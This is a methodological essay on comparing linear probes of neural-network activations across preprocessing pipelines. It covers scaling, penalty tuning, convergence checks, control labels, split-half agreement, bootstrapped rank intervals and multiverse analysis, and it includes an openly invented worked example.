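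A learned gain can also reduce the size of the weights needed to read a property. For counts up to L, Shaffy and colleagues prove that the largest weight vector in their one-layer model must grow in proportion to L^(3/2) with plain normalisation after attention, but only L^(3/4) with a learned gain and bias. For L = 256, that is 4,096 versus 64, ignoring constant factors. The gain multiplies the weights of the final linear read-out, so the two can share the amplification. A count could therefore be much easier for a probe with an L2 penalty to decode after the gain than before it, although both sets of activations contain the same information.

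## How to make probing comparisons robust to preprocessing

No single preprocessing method suits every purpose, so a comparison should start by defining what the probes are supposed to show. The next steps are to fix the splits, fit the scalers, tune and check each probe, and repeat the runs before comparing rankings.

### Fix the question first

| Question | Activations to probe | Preprocessing |
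|---|---|---|
| Is the information present at all? | The residual stream | Several kinds, each with its own tuned penalty |
| Can the next block read it? | The block's actual input | Only the model's own normalisation, if any |
| Will a deployed monitor work? | Whatever the monitor will receive | Only steps that work on a single new prompt |

For the first question, a probe needs to succeed under only one pipeline, provided the researcher chose that pipeline on validation data and scored it on separate test data. If the probe fails under one pipeline, that is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the regularization penalty or the scaling may have been unsuitable.

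Software can make it hard to collect the right activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that for Pythia models, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states has already passed through the final LayerNorm. In Mamba, a non-transformer design that also has a residual stream, each block returns its own output separately from the stream. Anyone who saves only the returned stream gets activations that are one block behind, with a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

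A monitor needs to be tested on new examples after all its settings are fixed. The 2026 paper *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* did this for five language models, using cross-validation to choose the layer, the penalty and the way of pooling tokens before scoring the probes on 152 separate code samples. The probes were right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% for the models' own yes-or-no answers.

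### Split, scale and tune

Every layer and pipeline should use the same data splits. Otherwise, two pipelines' scores could differ only because one had easier test examples. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) fixed their splits before probing 49 points in Gemma-4-12B for properties of speech. Where the task allowed it, they also kept all of a speaker's recordings on the same side of a split, so that a probe couldn't benefit from recognising a voice. Prompts written from one template should also stay on the same side of a split.

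The scaler should be fitted on the training examples alone, to prevent leakage, and saved with the probe. Rios-Sialer and colleagues saved each scaler to disk with its probe and reapplied it in later evaluation and steering. Without the scaler, the probe's weights are ambiguous, because a weight of 2 on a z-scored dimension is equivalent to a raw weight of 20 if σ is 0.1, but 0.04 if σ is 50.

The penalty λ also needs to be tuned separately for each layer and pipeline. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts protein structures, z-scores the activations within each training fold but uses one fixed penalty throughout. Z-scoring makes a fixed penalty more comparable between layers, but it doesn't make that penalty equally suitable for every property, as Gao and colleagues' uneven gains from tuning showed.

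In the code-security paper, all five models ended up with the smallest of only three penalty constants, so a wider search might have improved the probes. A rule for breaking ties also helps, because otherwise the choice can depend on the order in which the software tries the values. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose the penalty with the lowest validation loss and broke ties in favor of the stronger penalty.

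Tuning can't make up for incomplete training. The loss of a penalised logistic regression has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the gradient shows how close training is to finishing. Johny and Sankoorikal required every entry of the gradient to be below 0.00001, and all 840 of their candidate logistic regressions passed. They then refitted the 120 selected probes to a tighter tolerance and checked that the validation AUC was stable.

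When pipelines differ in scale, predictions that stay stable under a tighter tolerance are better evidence that a probe has converged than a small gradient alone. Gradients shrink along with the activations, so a fixed gradient threshold is easier to meet at a layer with small activations, even if its probe is further from the best weights.

### Repeat over splits and seeds

Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes ten times at each layer and averaged the test accuracies. The standard deviation between runs was 0.02 on average and 0.09 at most. Averaging over runs reduces the noise from training, but all ten runs used the same test images, and a two-way task had 100 of them. At 80% accuracy, the choice of 100 test images alone adds a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which more seeds on the same images would not reduce. Repeating the analysis over different splits shows how much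 the results depend on the choice of examples.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the evaluation seed. Ye and colleagues compared eight models of brain activity on detecting mild cognitive impairment, with 292 participants in total. The models' mean accuracies ranged from 50.7% to 59.7%, with standard deviations of 2.1 to 7.7 points over five evaluation seeds, so most of their ranking is uncertain.

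Scores from different cross-validation splits aren't independent, because their training sets overlap. Johny and Sankoorikal found a gain of 1.7 points in one comparison, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.3. Correcting for the overlap widened the interval to −1.0 to 4.4, so the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

A researcher who reports the accuracy of the best layer should choose that layer using data other than the test set. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divides its data into three parts, uses two of them to choose the best of 12 layers, and tests that layer on the third. Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy instead would have raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This increase is small, but it can exceed the difference between nearly tied layers or categories.

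### Chance levels and control labels

The correction that Theodoridis and colleagues use divides by 1 − chance, so it magnifies errors more on tasks with fewer classes. A standard error of 4 percentage points becomes 0.08 on a two-way task and 0.05 on a five-way task, so the intervals need the same rescaling as the scores.

They also set negative values to zero, which biases averages upwards. Suppose a two-way probe has no signal and its accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. Its corrected score averages 0 over many repetitions, but the average rises to about 0.04 if negative scores are set to zero before averaging. It's better to keep negative values, as Rahul and colleagues do for their regression probes, at least until after averaging.

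When classes differ in size, chance accuracy isn't one divided by the number of classes. If 90% of examples are negative, a probe that always answers "negative" is 90% accurate. The correction for chance gives this probe a score of 0.8 if chance is set at 50%, and 0 if it is set at 90%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, avoids this problem. When Jiang probed models for the number of open brackets in Python code, where a few counts were far more common than the rest, plain and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55.

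Control labels test the whole pipeline for leaks. The researcher shuffles the labels and repeats every later step, including scaling and tuning. Performance should fall to chance, so a clearly higher score suggests that label information is leaking into the test set. Each pipeline needs its own control because its preprocessing may cause a leak.

Rahul and colleagues ran a control with shuffled labels at every layer. For phone identity (which of 57 speech sounds is present), they used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. The real score peaked at 0.646 and fell to 0.08 at the last layer, while the control stayed near 0.015. Without the control, 0.08 would look like failure, but it is well above the score for shuffled labels. Control scores for the regression probes were usually slightly below zero, but in deeper layers they sometimes became strongly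 negative. They attribute this to sensitivity to the data split or to numerical problems, and they put little weight on isolated results from those layers.

A single shuffle of the labels isn't enough with a small test set, because control accuracy on 100 examples from two equal classes has a standard error of 5 points. Shuffling also doesn't reveal confounds. If prompts in one category usually end in a full stop, shuffling removes the link between the labels and the full stop along with the link between the labels and the property being probed.

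Control inputs can reveal other artefacts. Johny and Sankoorikal repeated a seizure-detection model's extra training with random noise in place of brain recordings. With the original probe recipe, training on noise accounted for 7.6 of the 9.2 points gained on the Siena data, so most of the apparent benefit didn't depend on what the recordings contained.

### Measure self-agreement, then agreement

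Once the probes are sound, the researcher can run the split-half check suggested for Bouwens's study on every pipeline. This takes four steps:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, with each category split evenly.
2. Run every pipeline from start to finish on each half, and rank the categories.
3. For self-agreement, correlate a pipeline's ranking on one half with its ranking on the other.
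4. For agreement between pipelines, correlate one pipeline's ranking on the first half with the other's on the second half, and the reverse.

Agreement between two pipelines and each pipeline's agreement with itself are both measured across separate, equally large sets of prompts, so errors that pipelines share on the same prompts can't inflate only one of them. Averaging over many random splits of the prompts makes both measures more stable. If two pipelines have the same true ranking, the attenuation formula predicts that their agreement will be about the square root of the product of their self-agreements.

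*One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study outside probing, shows how to use a score's agreement with itself as a baseline. It compares six ways of scoring the diversity and novelty of generated text. When each score was computed separately on two halves of the prompts, the results agreed at 0.969 or higher, but different scores agreed with each other only moderately. Noise can't explain that gap, so the scores measure somewhat different things.

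*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) randomly split the human respondents in half 1,000 times. When questions were ranked by their mean answer, the two halves agreed at 0.98, while a language model's predictions agreed with the human ranking at only 0.71, so sampling noise in the human data doesn't explain the model's errors. For a ranking based on ideology, the halves agreed at only 0.35. One model's predictions agreed with a half at 0.47, which is low compared with 1 but higher than the agreement between halves. This is possible because the predictions have no sampling noise of their own.

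A correlation describes the whole ranking, but a researcher can find which positions are uncertain by bootstrapping the prompts. This means drawing the same number of prompts from each category with replacement, recomputing the accuracies and ranks, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a category's ranks is the 95% interval for its rank. All pipelines should use the same draws so that the differences between them are paired.

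The quick version of resampling reuses each prompt's held-out prediction, so it doesn't account for noise from training. The full version retrains the probes on every resample. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) retrained their probes on 10,000 resamples of the 70 events in their training texts to compare the motives a model attributes to a whistleblower with the motives that probes find in its activations.

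When probes are retrained on resampled data, copies of one prompt can end up in both the training and the test set unless the researcher keeps them together. A resample also contains fewer distinct examples, about 44 of the 70 on average, so the retrained probes may differ systematically from the original. That may be why two of Wu and Shi's estimates, −0.12 and −0.15, are at the ends of their 95% intervals.

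Where rank intervals overlap, reporting ties or coarse bins is safer than reporting an exact order. The same applies to layers. Jiang trained a four-layer Mamba model several times on a bracket task, and the probes reached 100% at more than one layer, so the "best" layer was layer 2 in some runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's performance by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and not at all at the other, and this difference looked like random variation between the trained models. Jiang now uses the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) bootstraps the peak layer and adds a tiny amount of noise to the scores so that the same tied layer isn't always selected.

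Rahul and colleagues report the best-scoring layer, the earliest layer within one standard error of its score, and the range of neighbouring layers with at least 95% of its score. That range depends on the scale of the score. If a two-way probe peaks at 98% accuracy, the cut-off is 93.1% accuracy when the score is plain accuracy, but 95.6% when the score is corrected for chance.

### An invented example

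Suppose a study has 600 prompts, 100 in each of six categories, and trains a six-way probe at one layer under three pipelines. It uses the same splits for all three and tunes the penalty separately for each. These numbers are invented. The agreement figures are the averages we would expect from sampling noise with 50 prompts per category in each half, assuming the accuracies in the final table are the true ones.

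| Agreement across halves | Raw | Z-scored | L2-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Z-scored | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| L2-normalised | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The raw and z-scored pipelines agree with each other about as well as each agrees with itself (shown on the diagonal). On the full data, their rankings correlate at 0.83 rather than 1 because three categories have almost equal accuracies.

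Judging by the self-agreements, L2 normalisation should agree with the other two pipelines at about 0.79 and 0.80, but the actual values are only 0.62 and 0.63. The shortfall comes from coding, where accuracy is 87% with z-scoring and 65% with L2 normalisation. That gap is almost four standard errors, even if the two pipelines' errors were independent.

The published table would give percentages correct, with 95% bootstrap intervals for the ranks in brackets:

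| Category | Raw | Z-scored | L2-normalised | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96 (1) | 97 (1) | 95 (1) | First |
| Coding | 86 (2–5) | 87 (2–5) | 65 (5) | Middle group; fifth after L2 normalisation |
| Arithmetic | 82 (2–5) | 84 (2–5) | 82 (2–4) | Middle group |
| Logic | 81 (2–5) | 83 (2–5) | 83 (2–4) | Middle group |
| Spatial | 83 (2–5) | 82 (2–5) | 80 (2–4) | Middle group |
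| Summarising | 44 (6) | 46 (6) | 43 (6) | Last |
| Shuffled labels | 17 | 16 | 17 | Chance is 16.7 |

### One primary pipeline or all of them

Several pipelines can be defensible even when the research question is fixed. Researchers can choose one in advance or run a multiverse analysis, which reports the result of every reasonable combination of choices. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that a single reported analysis covers only one of these combinations.

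Choosing the preprocessing in advance suits tests of a specific prediction or of a monitor with a known design. Wu and Shi developed their method on a pilot, then registered the layers, the exclusion rules and the decision rule before generating new simulated respondents. The main results matched the pilot to within 0.02. Registration protects against picking the most favourable pipeline afterwards, but it doesn't test whether the pipeline is suitable. The pilot and the main study used the same one, so any error caused by the preprocessing would appear in both.

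A multiverse is better for an exploratory ranking, where nobody has a strong reason to prefer one pipeline. The computation is usually manageable, because researchers need to collect the activations only once and linear probes are small. Interpreting the results is harder. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) needs six figures to show the 960 combinations in one reanalysis, and *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes condensing such results as an open problem. Researchers often fit a regression to find which choice matters most, but this can mislead them if the regression fits badly.

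Counting the pipelines that favour each model can also mislead if some pipelines are equivalent. Leutenegger compared a trained and an untrained image network under 36 combinations of normalisation and distance measure. The 95% interval favoured the untrained network in 13 combinations and the trained one in 9. But 12 of the combinations were only 4 distinct analyses, because centring doesn't change Euclidean distances. Among the 28 distinct analyses, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive.

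Some probing pipelines are also duplicates of each other. For a fully trained linear probe with a well-tuned regularisation strength λ and an unpenalised offset, raw activations, centred activations, and activations divided by one number per layer should count as one pipeline.

Leutenegger also ran a primary analysis with a written plan, and the trained network came out ahead in every training run. He acknowledges that some of the results were already known before that analysis, so it wasn't blind. Still, reporting a primary result alongside the multiverse is more informative than reporting either alone, because readers can see which result the researcher committed to and which choices would have changed it.

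Researchers may be more tempted to report selectively as analyses become easier to run. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI systems given the same data and hypothesis produced many defensible analyses with different conclusions, and that explicit encouragement could steer those conclusions. It recommends multiverse reporting and publishing the exact prompts.

### Standardise by default?

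The main argument for z-scoring is that uneven variances interfere with both training and the penalty. Z-scoring also lets one range of learning rates and penalties work for more layers.

Supporters of raw activations can reply that careful tuning and full training already deal with overall scale. Raw activations also need no estimates of σ, which are unreliable in small samples, and they allow direct comparison with most earlier work. Dimensions with more variance may also be more important to the network, in which case the probe's inputs should keep those differences in variance.

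The last argument is the weakest. Timkey and van Schijndel found that dominant dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet can have little effect on the model's predictions. Tuning λ is a better argument, but a single λ can't correct differences between dimensions.

There is a stronger case for raw activations when researchers want to use the probe's direction. Converting a z-scored probe to raw coordinates divides its weights by σ, which can put large weights on dimensions that barely vary. Jiang compared how much activations vary along each probe's direction and along random ones. For a pretrained Mamba model on parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), the ratio averaged 1.0, meaning activations varied about as much along the probe's direction as along a random one. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, although removing a larger set of directions destroyed most of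 the model's ability. Jiang doesn't interpret the removal of a single direction if this ratio is below three.

I think z-scoring is the better default for comparing accuracies, provided there are enough examples to estimate σ and the penalty is still tuned. Raw activations with an equally thorough search should be the standard second pipeline. Johny and Sankoorikal likewise recommend running the same search on both and reporting absolute scores as well as differences, because a large difference between two badly trained probes is weak evidence about the activations.
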